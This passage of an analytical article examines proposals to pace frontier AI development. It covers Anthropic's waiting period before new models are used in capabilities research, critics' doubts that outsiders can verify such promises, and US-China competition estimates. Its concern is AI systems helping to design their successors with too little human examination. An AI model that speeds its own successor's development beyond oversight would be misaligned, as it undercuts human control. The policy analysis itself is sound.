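The choice thus raises the same dispute over whether later training mostly draws out what pretraining created. If it does, Pachocki's limit would slow nearly everything that matters. But earlier experiments suggest that reinforcement learning adds most on long jobs, and automated research is mostly long jobs. If so, a limit on loss alone would leave open the route to automated research that worries him.

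The waiting period in the table delays the use of new models in AI research. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, and Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes such a model every 90 days, the newest one doubles the speed of research, and the previous one multiplies it by 1.8. A 14-day wait would then reduce the progress in each cycle by less than 2 percent, and a 90-day wait would reduce it by 10 percent. On these assumptions, the rule would barely slow research. Its main value would be giving people time to examine a model before it helps design its successor.

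### Opposition from both sides

Some critics think Anthropic is doing too little, and that nobody can verify what it does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the new run begin. Anthropic's October stock market filing listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. The article argues that something moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. Embedded evaluators could settle this if they had real access. Mowshowitz reports that the companies, which have trade secrets to protect, have so far given them less access than a full employee would have.

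Calvin's list of Anthropic's other activities is harder to reconcile with pacing. It includes deals for $500 billion of compute, a team to design its own chips and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices, including a delayed release of Mythos and support for export controls. No one has shown either list to be wrong, and a company that believed AGI was near and that it should stay at the front would do the things on both.

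The political opposition to slowing AI development has more power. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and a few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. He then signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Amodei's plan depends on Congress acting, because he thinks "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

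Much of this opposition comes from the fear that China would take the lead. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it if Chinese companies kept their pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they would probably slow down too. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each release for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap would stay about the same.

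Limits on compute would shrink the American lead, but by less than the loss of chips suggests. If each tenfold increase in compute brings an equal gain in ability, a company that gives up half its compute loses less than a third of one such gain. This estimate assumes that Chinese companies will still need someone to follow. If AI systems begin to discover better training methods on their own, a company some months behind could use its own systems to find them, and an American slowdown would do much less to hold it back.
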